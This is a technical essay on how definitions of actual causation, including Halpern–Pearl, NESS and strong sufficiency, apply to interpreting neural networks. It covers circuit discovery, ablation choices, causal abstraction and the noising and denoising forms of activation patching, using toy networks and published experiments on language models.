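Under direct sufficiency, only the direct inputs to an outcome can be its causes, so neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's is a cause of the bottle shattering. Strong sufficiency counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. A chain from Billy's throw would have to pass through his rock's hit, which did not happen, and his rock's miss does not guarantee that the bottle shatters. Adding Suzy's hit to a set containing Billy's throw makes the set sufficient, but it would then be sufficient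 without his throw.

Strong sufficiency gives the same result in the three-component network, where P = 1 and the backup stayed at B = 0. P = 1 guarantees a "yes" because B cannot go below 0. B = 0 alone does not guarantee a "yes", and any set that includes P = 1 is sufficient without B = 0.

Beckers prefers the definition that combines strong sufficiency with an alternative value. Under this definition, C = c is a cause if three conditions hold. First, C = c, together with some set of actual values, is strongly sufficient for the outcome through some network of intermediate components. Second, some alternative value of C, together with the same set, is not sufficient through any part of that network. Third, C is minimal.

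Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition makes a similar correction to the plain NESS test. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing guarantees that her rock does not hit, which together with Billy's throw guarantees that his rock does. The plain test therefore counts her not throwing as a cause of the shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable. Under counterfactual NESS, C = c is a cause if it is a NESS cause along some path, and some alternative value of C would not be a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. Suzy's not throwing fails the second condition, because if she had thrown, her throw would have been a NESS cause of the shattering through her rock's hit alone, which is part of the original path.

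| Value | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS | Counterfactual NESS | Strong sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two inputs, either enough | part | cause | cause | cause |
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no | no |
| Suzy's not throwing, when Billy's rock breaks the bottle | no | cause | no | no |
| The henchman's shot | no | cause | cause | cause |
| Flipping the railway switch, with one variable for the track | no | cause | no | no |

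The henchman's shot is a cause under all three definitions based on sufficiency, because one bullet guarantees the death. H = 9 is also a cause, as long as the early component E cannot go negative and cancel it. Whether flipping the railway switch is a cause still depends on the choice of variables. If each track has its own variable, flipping the switch is a cause under all four definitions.

Strong sufficiency can still count an idle component as a cause. Consider a unit that copies input B if a selector C is on, and copies input A otherwise. A, B and C are all on, so the unit copies B and ignores A. A and B together guarantee that the unit is on whatever the selector does, but B alone does not, so A = 1 counts as a cause under all three definitions based on sufficiency. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also makes A = 1 part of a joint cause, because switching off both A and C turns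 the unit off, while switching off only one does not. Adding separate components for "B passed on" and "A passed on" removes A from the causes under all four definitions.

### Circuits as sufficient sets

Researchers who look for circuits also look for sufficient sets. They keep some components and ablate the rest, meaning that they replace the other components' values with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three standards for the result:

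- **Faithfulness:** the circuit's output, with the rest ablated, is close to the full model's.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes all the important paths that affect the output.
- **Sparsity:** the circuit is a small share of the model.

A faithful circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is ablated. If it is also minimal, meaning that removing any member makes it unfaithful, each member is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

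The correspondence with NESS is loose, though, because a circuit only has to work with the chosen replacement values for the other components, while a directly sufficient set has to work with any values. The stricter requirement would be hard to meet in a transformer, where components add their outputs to a shared sum, so a large enough value from outside the set could cancel almost anything the set contributes.

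The members of a circuit may also recompute their values after the ablation, while a NESS set contains only actual values. In the three-component network, P alone is a faithful circuit because the answer stays "yes" when we set B to 0. But B, the idle backup, is also faithful alone because it takes over when we set P to 0. The network therefore has two minimal circuits, even though only P produced the answer in the actual run. To find out what caused that answer, a researcher has to check whether the ablation changed the values of the circuit's components.

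Minimality also has several grades. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists four:

- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one particular member makes the circuit unfaithful.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single member does.
- **Subset-minimal:** no smaller selection of its members is faithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer members.

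The paper gives an example of a three-member circuit that is locally minimal, although its first member is faithful on its own. This can happen if the second and third members cancel each other out, so that removing only one of them disturbs the output. Removing members one at a time therefore does not prove that a circuit is as small as it could be. Directly sufficient sets avoid this problem. Adding actual values to such a set never makes it insufficient, so if no single member can be removed, no group of members can be removed either.

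Completeness has two definitions. The original one requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike whenever a researcher removes the same part of the circuit from both. In the three-component network, the circuit {P} fails this test, because removing P changes the circuit's answer but not the full network's. A complete circuit must therefore include the backup. That requirement is reasonable for a description of how the network performs a task, but not for a list of what caused one answer. The second definition, used by Chen, Yang and colleagues, requires only that removing the circuit severely damages the full model's performance.

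The paper then considers three kinds of connection. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit contains | Smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs | any one input |
| OR | any one input | all inputs |
| ADDER | all inputs | all inputs |

For the AND and OR gates, the middle column lists the minimal sufficient sets and the right column lists the causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. One active input is enough to turn on an OR gate, so a search for a small, faithful circuit will leave out all but one input of each OR gate. In the language models that Chen, Yang and colleagues studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

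### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an OR gate with two inputs has two minimal circuits, so it is unsurprising if a network has many. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a small network's behaviour with zero error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

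Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom with the name that appears only once. They selected connections between components rather than the components themselves, and set every other connection to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total, and both produced the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance.

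The researchers also found a circuit with three connections. None of them was indispensable to the model, because the search could still find another good circuit after any one was removed. The three-connection circuit may still have needed all of them, since a connection can be necessary for one circuit to work without being necessary for the model to perform the task.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that several circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which stay mostly inactive until a researcher disables the primary ones. I don't think the accuracy scores alone establish this. To test the second circuit, the researchers switched off nearly all of the first, so the second could have been acting as a backup, as B does when P is set to 0. We would also need to know whether the second circuit's components did the same work in the intact model.

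Another result suggests that the circuits are not simply two inputs to an OR gate. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else lowered accuracy to 46%, about as good as guessing between the two names. This removed just 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, the ones it shares with the first. Either those 96 connections were essential to the second circuit, or some connections outside it interfered with it. If they interfered, a set of connections that is sufficient with everything else off can become insufficient when more of the model is running.

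Circuits can also differ because the search is unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones, or just paraphrasing them, can produce a substantially different circuit. Finding different circuits with two sets of prompts is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms, unless someone also tests each circuit on the other set, as Rai and colleagues did.

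### Reproducing a behaviour and removing it

The two families of definitions agree more about which values matter than the "either" unit suggests. Halpern has proposed treating "part of a cause" as synonymous with "cause" under the modified definition, which makes both of that unit's inputs causes under both families. With this change, the families agree for any unit whose inputs can only help it fire and do not depend on one another, because an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set whose removal stops the unit.

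Minimal sufficient sets group the inputs differently from the minimal sets whose removal stops the output. Suppose a unit fires if C is on, or if A and B are both on, and all three are on. The minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}. To stop the unit, we have to turn off at least one member of each, so the minimal sets to remove are {A, C} and {B, C}. A researcher who wants the smallest part of a network that reproduces a behaviour needs only one sufficient set, but deleting the behaviour requires removing at least one member of every sufficient set.

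The two families disagree about which values matter when some inputs depend on others. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* considers a unit that is on if A is on, or if X and D are both on. All three inputs are on. If D is independent of A, or if A copies D, then X is part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. But if D copies A, X is not part of any cause, because switching off A also switches off D and stops the unit. Under strong sufficiency, X is a cause in all three cases, since X and D guarantee the outcome and D alone does not. Beckers considers this consistency an advantage, and it is if we want to know what the unit responded to. But someone planning an intervention also needs to know that switching off A is enough to stop the unit when D copies A.

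An experiment that changes an answer cannot show how many circuits could have produced it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small study of three language models, used questions that take two steps to answer. For example, a question about *The Lion King* requires first identifying the main character, Simba, and then reaching the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two minimal subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect on their own.

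These sets change the answer rather than reproduce it. A circuit that leaves out any one of them entirely will probably fail if the omitted neurons take the replacement values, so finding two separate sets that each change the answer does not mean that the model has two circuits for it.

The separate subsets were much more common when the model's margin for the right answer was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13). Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results. But we would expect the same pattern from a threshold unit. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and when a sum is only just above its threshold, many small sets of inputs can bring it below.

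## Choosing the components, their alternative values and the outcome

The Halpern–Pearl definition and the definitions based on sufficiency apply to any function. But most examples so far had yes-or-no outcomes and components with a few possible values, while nearly every quantity in a neural network is a real number. A researcher has to decide which fact about the output to explain, which other values a component could have taken, and what counts as one component. Each decision can change the list of causes.

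### From a logit to an event

A cause is always the cause of an event, here called the outcome. Halpern builds outcomes from statements that a variable has a particular value, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The simplest such statement about a logit is that it equals a specific number, such as 3.17, but this is a poor choice of outcome because almost any change in the network would make it false. In the three-component network with P = 1 and B = 0, raising B to 0.1 raises Y from 1 to 1.1. The idle backup B is therefore a but-for cause of Y being exactly 1, although it is not a cause of the "yes".

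A threshold avoids this problem, but the result depends on where we put it. P fails the but-for test at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8, because setting P to 0.7 leaves the backup at ReLU(1 − 1.05) = 0, so Y = 0.7 and the answer becomes "no". Any other value of P between 0.4 and 0.8 would also change the answer. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts P as a cause at both thresholds, but with different witnesses. We have to hold B at 0 when the threshold is 0.5, but can leave it free when we raise the threshold to 0.8.

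For a language model, it is more natural to define the outcome by comparing the logits of different tokens, because a single logit has no cutoff like the threshold a bank's loan model uses to accept or reject applicants. Suppose the logits are 5 for "Anna", 4 for "the" and 3 for "Tom", and one component adds 2 to both names. Without it, "Anna" drops to 3, below "the", so the component is a but-for cause of the answer "Anna". But it is not a cause of "Anna" scoring higher than "Tom", because that difference is 2 with or without the component. Researchers who measure only the difference between the two names will miss components that raise the logits of names in general.

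### Changed to what?

Condition AC2 holds if *some* alternative value would change the outcome, so the result also depends on which values are available. Halpern assumes for simplicity that each variable has finitely many possible values. A network running on a computer meets this assumption, since a number stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values. But a component may never take most of those values on any input.

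If we allow them anyway, far too many components become causes. For example, B = 0 became a but-for cause once B could be −1. In a transformer, we could usually change the answer by adding a large enough vector to almost any component's output, provided the vector favours a rival token.

One remedy is to allow only values that the network produces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it takes on another input. Activation patching usually does this. In the three-component network, however, B is ReLU(x − 1.5x), which is 0 for every input of 0 or more. If the network receives only such inputs, no interchange intervention can directly activate B, the backup. B becomes active only if we first change P, for instance by giving P its value from input 0 while x stays at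 1. A recursive interchange intervention may use the value that B takes in this altered run. A researcher therefore has to decide whether "values that the network produces" includes values that appear only after an earlier intervention.

In practice, most experiments try one replacement value for each component. The common choices, as Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define them, are:

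- **Zero ablation:** set the component to 0.
- **Mean ablation:** use its average over the prompts for a task.
- **Resample ablation:** use its value on another prompt, chosen at random.
- **Counterfactual ablation:** use its value on a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names.
- **Optimal ablation:** use the single constant that, on average over the task, changes the model's predictions least.

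These choices can give different answers even in our small network. Suppose the task has two equally common inputs, 0 and 1, and we replace P in the run with x = 1.

| Replacement for P | P | B | Y | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes | no |
| Value from the input 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

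At a threshold of 0.8, only mean ablation changes the answer, and it does so by setting P to 0.5, a value P never takes on either input. If P can take any value from 0 to 1, mean ablation correctly identifies a but-for cause that the other methods miss. Mean ablation is misleading if P can only be 0 or 1, because P is then not a but-for cause.

The optimal constant is 0 because the network then gives its original output on both inputs, with the backup producing the whole output when x = 1. Optimal ablation therefore assigns P zero importance, although P supplied the whole output before the ablation.

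Li and Janson would probably accept this result, because they want to know how well the model could have done without the component. They argue that replacing a value deletes information about the prompt and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the rest of the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Both deletion and spoofing can hurt performance, but only the harm from deletion measures how important the component was.

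Among replacements that carry no information about the prompt, the optimal constant gives the lowest loss. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it picks, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. If another replacement of this kind gives a higher loss, the difference must be due to spoofing.

That difference was large when Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11% as much as zero ablation did, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. Researchers also use optimal ablation to search for circuits. *MIB* (2025),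 a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the component's mean and adjusts it to reduce the loss.

Optimal ablation is nearly the opposite of AC2, however, because it uses the value that does the least damage, while AC2 requires only a permitted value that would change the outcome. A low score shows that replacing the component with one constant is fairly harmless on average, but the component may still have caused a particular answer.

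Counterfactual ablation seems the most informative method for explaining a single answer, because it tests whether the model would still have said "Anna" if this head had behaved as it does when the names are different. Li and Janson object that suitable pairs of prompts take ingenuity to construct and don't exist for every task, and that the replacement may still carry useful information about the original prompt. Retained information is a problem for measuring a component's total importance, but less of a problem for explaining why the model gave one answer rather than another.

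### Normal and far-fetched alternatives

Another option is to allow every alternative but give less weight to the strange ones. In the version of Halpern's normality proposal discussed earlier, an abnormal witness does not count at all. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) also uses normality to rank causes, giving each the rank of its most normal witness. The higher a cause ranks, the more willing people should be to call it a cause.

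If we let B take the value −1 and return the threshold to 0.5, P = 1 and B = 0 are both causes. The witness for P sets P to 0 and holds B at 0, a pair of values that the network produces when x = 0. The witness for B sets B to −1, a value the network never produces. We can reasonably call the first witness more normal and rank P higher. Ranking also keeps P as a cause, whereas excluding abnormal witnesses might rule it out.

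But a network's weights do not include a ranking of situations. A researcher could rank them by how often each combination of values occurs in the training data, but this is a further choice, and in a large network almost every exact combination is unique.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tries to derive the ranking from the system's own behaviour. It deals with agents that learn by trial and error in settings with continuous values. In its example, a pusher, a block and an obstacle are on a line from 0 to 100. The pusher starts at 49 and moves two units right, pushing the block from 50 to 52. The obstacle is behind them at 20. Under the existing definitions, the obstacle's position is a cause of the block's movement, because the obstacle would have stopped the block if it had been directly in front of the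 block. The same would be true of every other object in the room, however far away.

They solve this by dividing all possible states into regions and labelling each region with the variables that matter there. Within a region, two states that agree on the labelled variables must have the same outcome. A set of variable values is a functional actual cause if the actual state lies in the region labelled with exactly those variables and changing the values would change the outcome, possibly with other variables held at their actual values. To keep the labels short, the definition also requires the division that minimizes the number of variables in each state's label, summed over all states.

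A smaller version of the example has 12 states. A mover starts at one of four positions, an obstacle stands at one of three, and the mover advances one step unless the obstacle is on the next square. An exhaustive search labels ten states "mover" and two "mover and obstacle". These labels contain 10 + 4 = 14 variables in total, compared with 24 if every state were labelled with both. The obstacle blocks the mover only in the two states with the longer label, so it is part of a cause only in those states.

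If we labelled every state with the full list of variables, the new condition would have no effect, leaving the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If we instead required the outcome to stay the same whatever values the unlabelled variables took, we would get direct sufficiency. Chuck and colleagues also suggest a stricter condition: a change must alter the outcome in at least a chosen percentage of states, rather than in just one.

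This approach handles distant obstacles well, but whether something is a cause in one run depends on the labels of all the other states. Adding more positions to the range can change which division is optimal. With continuous values, we also need a way to measure the size of each region. The definition treats all states as equally likely, and the paper leaves weighting by likelihood to future work.

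Because exhaustive search is impossible in larger settings, Chuck and colleagues trained one network to choose the relevant variables and another to predict the outcome from those alone. In a simulated pushing task, this method misidentified causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best alternative, which used gradients. A method that varied each object's position and checked whether the predicted outcome changed was wrong 41% of the time. This higher error rate is partly due to the choice of correct answers, which came from the simulator's record of which objects had interacted. A method that looks for any position that would change the outcome will disagree with that record. The experiments also used objects in simulated environments, so they don't show how well the approach would work inside a language model.

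### Variables that can be set separately

In a Halpern–Pearl model, each equation must give a result for every combination of values of the other variables, so we must be able to set the variables separately. A model can't contain both a neuron and a variable defined as twice that neuron's value, because setting one would also set the other.

The residual stream of a transformer is a sum of component outputs, but it can still be a separate variable because a program can overwrite it after the heads have added their results, so that it no longer equals their sum. However, holding the whole stream after one layer at its actual value blocks all influence from earlier components. A later head also receives only the total, so no variable represents what it received from a particular earlier head. Path patching, described in a later section, addresses this by treating the connections between components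 as separate variables.

If we kept only the stream, we could not recover each head's contribution, because outputs of 3 and −1 add up to the same total as outputs of 1 and 1.

It is even less clear how to divide up a single vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes three views of where a network stores a piece of information: in particular neurons, in directions that may combine many neurons, or in some nonlinear function of the activations. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) connects the second view with superposition, in which the directions for different concepts do not line up with the neurons.

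Two neurons are enough to show that this matters for actual causation. Suppose N₁ and N₂ are ReLU neurons, both equal to 1. We can describe the same activations with their sum and difference:

- U = N₁ + N₂ = 2
- V = N₁ − N₂ = 0

Apart from scaling, this is a 45-degree rotation of the axes. No information is lost, because N₁ = (U + V)/2 and N₂ = (U − V)/2. But the causes of a "yes" are different:

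| Answer is "yes" if | Causes among the neurons | Causes among U and V |
|---|---|---|
| N₁ + N₂ ≥ 1 | one joint cause: N₁ = 1 and N₂ = 1 | one cause: U = 2 |
| N₁ ≥ 1 | one cause: N₁ = 1 | two causes: U = 2; V = 0 |

In the first row, the two neurons overdetermine the answer, but setting U to 0 sets both neurons to 0 and so changes the answer in one step. In the second row, the output doesn't depend on N₂, but U and V both depend on N₁, so changing either U or V can change the answer. The number of parts in a cause therefore depends on the choice of components as well as on the network.

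The rotation also restricts which values U and V can take together. Each neuron can take any value of 0 or more regardless of the other, but V can't be larger than U. For example, setting U to 0 and V to 1 would require N₂ = −0.5. We can set U and V independently only if we allow activations that ReLU neurons can't produce.

Learned features add another ambiguity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. The list usually has more features than there are neurons, so the same activation can be written as a sum in several ways. Suppose our list contains one feature for each neuron and a third for both neurons together. The "yes" in the first row has a single cause if the autoencoder describes the activation (1, 1) with the third feature, but a joint cause with two parts if it uses the first two.

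### When a group of neurons counts as one variable

The theory of causal abstraction gives a test for whether a simpler set of variables is legitimate. It compares a detailed model, such as a network, with a coarser one, such as an algorithm. One rule translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another translates interventions. The algorithm is an exact description of the network if intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

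*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this test doesn't locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A stricter form, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable of the algorithm its own block of network variables. The blocks don't overlap, and some network variables may be left unused.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are the same, checks whether the last two are the same, and compares the results. In the network, one pair of neurons computes H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 when the first two inputs are the same, and otherwise exactly one is 1. The algorithm's first variable therefore corresponds to whether H₁ and H₂ are equal, and another pair of neurons does the same for the last two inputs.

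Even when the abstraction is exact, the two levels can have different numbers of causes. If all four inputs are 0, both comparisons return "same", and the final answer is also "same". In the algorithm, the result of the first comparison is a but-for cause. In the network, setting either H₁ or H₂ to 1 makes the pair unequal and changes the answer, so H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 0 are each a but-for cause. The abstraction only guarantees that interventions on the whole pair have the same effect as the matching interventions in the algorithm.

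Trained networks rarely have such tidy blocks. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a network on this kind of comparison. The researchers found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables until they rotated the activations of a hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow the network's variables to be translated into new ones before they are grouped into blocks, as long as the translation loses no information.

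They also show how odd such a translation can be. In one circuit, D₁ compares the first two inputs, but nothing uses the result. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂, so D₁ is not a cause of the output. But if we define B₁ = D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, the circuit turns into the algorithm above, in which B₁ *is* a cause. To set B₁ in the original circuit, we would also have to rewrite the equation for D₂. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit carries out the algorithm, and answer that it depends on which translations we allow.

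### Alignments that fit any network

If we allow every translation, causal abstraction becomes almost meaningless. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm can be matched to any neural network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
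- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The interventions also use only values that occur when the network or algorithm runs on some input, including values that occur after an earlier intervention of this kind. Roughly, the match is possible because each layer retains all the information in the input, so a sufficiently complicated function can extract any variable that the algorithm uses. After an intervention, the same function can supply activations that make the network give the required answer, so the function may perform all the computation that we attribute to the network.

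The assumptions are fairly mild but not always true. A layer of ReLU neurons loses information if many inputs set all its neurons to 0. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information if its numbers have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that some language models may be unable to produce certain outputs.

Their experiments suggest that the result matters in practice. They trained translation functions and measured how often an intervention had the effect that the algorithm predicted. The task was again to complete sentences with the right name, and the algorithm's one internal variable represented which of the two names appears again. With a nonlinear translation, interventions always had the predicted effect, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But they could not always learn such a function.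 For another algorithm, which copies its first input to an internal variable, interventions had the predicted effect only about 50% of the time, apparently because the translation function was too small.

One possible response is to require the translation to work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. They regard the proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because its translation needs perfect knowledge of the network. But the trained translations did work on new prompts that used names from the training set, so the strength of such a test depends on how much the new examples differ from the training examples.

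A second response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. As one of the language models learned the task, the match under linear translations improved roughly in line with its accuracy, while the most complex nonlinear translation matched almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a nonlinear translation, although researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks.

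Linear translations are not safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes a hypothetical neuron added to a language model. The neuron, G, records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. It is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another variable, S, is 0 for both words and makes the next verb plural if it rises above, say, 0.5.

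As in the two-neuron example, we can define U = S + G and V = S − G. For "man", U = −1 and V = 1. For "woman", U = 1. If we give the "man" sentence the value of U from the "woman" sentence and leave V unchanged, then S = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Nothing in the model uses G, but the experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", because U combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output.

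The paper proves that an invertible linear translation can always create such a feature if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. It also reports a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for addition has a variable for whether to carry a one. Using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a direction that seemed to be this variable. If it is, then replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Interventions of this kind usually changed the answer as predicted.

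However, when the researchers removed the two-dimensional space containing this direction, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy. This result and the geometry of the space suggest that the model does not normally use the direction to carry a one. The small drop in accuracy is not conclusive by itself, because other parts of the model may have compensated, as B does when we set P to 0.

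## What activation patching finds and misses

The swaps in the addition experiment are a form of activation patching, the standard way to measure how much a component affects a network's output. Patching gives a number, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition determines only whether a component is a cause.

### Two prompts and a replacement

Patching requires the original prompt, a, whose output we want to explain, and an alternative prompt, a′. For the sentence about Anna and Tom, the alternative could be "Paul and Rita went to the shop, and Carl gave a drink to". We also need to express the output as a number, Y. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the difference between two logits, here the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom".

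Noising puts a component's alternative value into the original run:

1. Run the network on a′ and save the component's value, M(a′).
2. Run it on a and record the output, Y(a).
3. Run it on a again, but overwrite the component with M(a′) and let everything downstream recompute. The output is now Y(a, M(a′)).

The result is the amount of output lost:

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising runs the network on a′, restores the component's original value, and measures how much output comes back:

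denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Researchers repeat this for every component and usually average over many pairs of prompts.

Both quantities come from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Other researchers use these names differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early study of gender bias in language models, used "natural indirect effect" for the denoising effect.

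Patching can only detect components whose values differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and the same sentence about Joe Biden with "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two leaders. It doesn't find a component that recognizes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

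### What each direction tests

Noising one component tests condition AC2 with an empty witness set and a single alternative value. If the answer changes, the component's original value is a but-for cause and therefore an actual cause. If the answer stays the same, the original value could still be a cause. A different alternative value might change the answer, or the same alternative value might change it when other components are held at their actual values. The component could also be part of a joint cause.

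Denoising tests whether the component's original value would bring about the outcome in a different context. It has no counterpart in AC2, which always keeps the original context, and is closer to weak sufficiency. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and recommends denoising as the test. But in a denoising run the other components are still active, with values determined by the alternative prompt and the restored component.

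An OR unit and an AND unit show how the two directions differ. Suppose each unit has two inputs, both 1 in the original run and both 0 in the alternative. In the three-component network with P, B and Y, the original input is x = 1 and the alternative is x = 0.

| Component | Verdict of the modified definition | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input of the OR unit | part of a joint cause | 0 | 1 |
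| One input of the AND unit | cause by itself | 1 | 0 |
| P, the primary component | cause by itself, with B held at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, the idle backup | no part of any cause | 0 | 0 |

Noising P activates the backup B, so Y does not change. Denoising P sets it to 1 while x stays at 0. B computes ReLU(0 − 1.5) = 0, so Y rises from 0 to 1. Patching B has no effect because B is 0 on both inputs.

Every cause in the table has an effect in exactly one direction, so patching in both directions finds all of them. But P's two scores match those of an input to the OR unit, so we can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination by the scores alone.

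Denoising can also give credit to a backup that contributed nothing. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw in the original run and neither throws in the alternative. Each child's throw has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, because one throw is enough to shatter the bottle. Billy's throw therefore scores as high as Suzy's, although his rock missed. Patching the variables for the hits distinguishes the two children. Suzy's hit scores 0 for noising and 1 for denoising, while Billy's scores 0 for both because his rock does not hit in either run.

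Whether patching finds a component also depends on the component's position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the alternative prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its original value already contains the result of everything before it. A large denoising effect therefore doesn't show which earlier components produced that value.

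### Overdetermined causes

Most studies use only noising, so they are prone to miss the inputs of OR units. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) seems to be the first paper to present this as a general problem with how interpretability researchers test for causes. He argued that changing one component at a time systematically misses causes when either one alone is enough to produce the effect.

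In one of his examples, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts the names of countries. Suppose either detector alone raises the third component's activation to 0.95, and both together raise it to 1. Noising both detectors would lower it to 0, but noising either one alone lowers it by only 0.05, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

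Mueller argued that this problem arises even though effects in neural networks are continuous rather than yes-or-no, because the measured effects would still be misleadingly small. Researchers also tend to keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which turns the continuous measurements back into yes-or-no judgments. He thought that missing even a few causes could be harmful, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the missing components would then be a biased sample.

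Mueller expected redundancy to be common because engineers can remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. This evidence is indirect, since it shows that a network can do without some of its parts, but not that two active components were each enough for a particular output. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He wrote that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference.

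Mueller thought that preemption would be easier to detect than overdetermination. A researcher could find the primary component by noising it, then look for components that become important once it is disabled. But the first step fails in the three-component network, where noising P has no effect. It works only if the backup compensates incompletely, which Heimersheim and Nanda say is typical. If the output were P + 0.7B, for example, noising P would lower it from 1 to 0.7. With overdetermination, noising may not reveal any component to start from, so Mueller recommended both disabling active components and activating inactive ones.

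### Why the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the gap between the two effects has a precise meaning. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives what they call the interaction effect:

interaction effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

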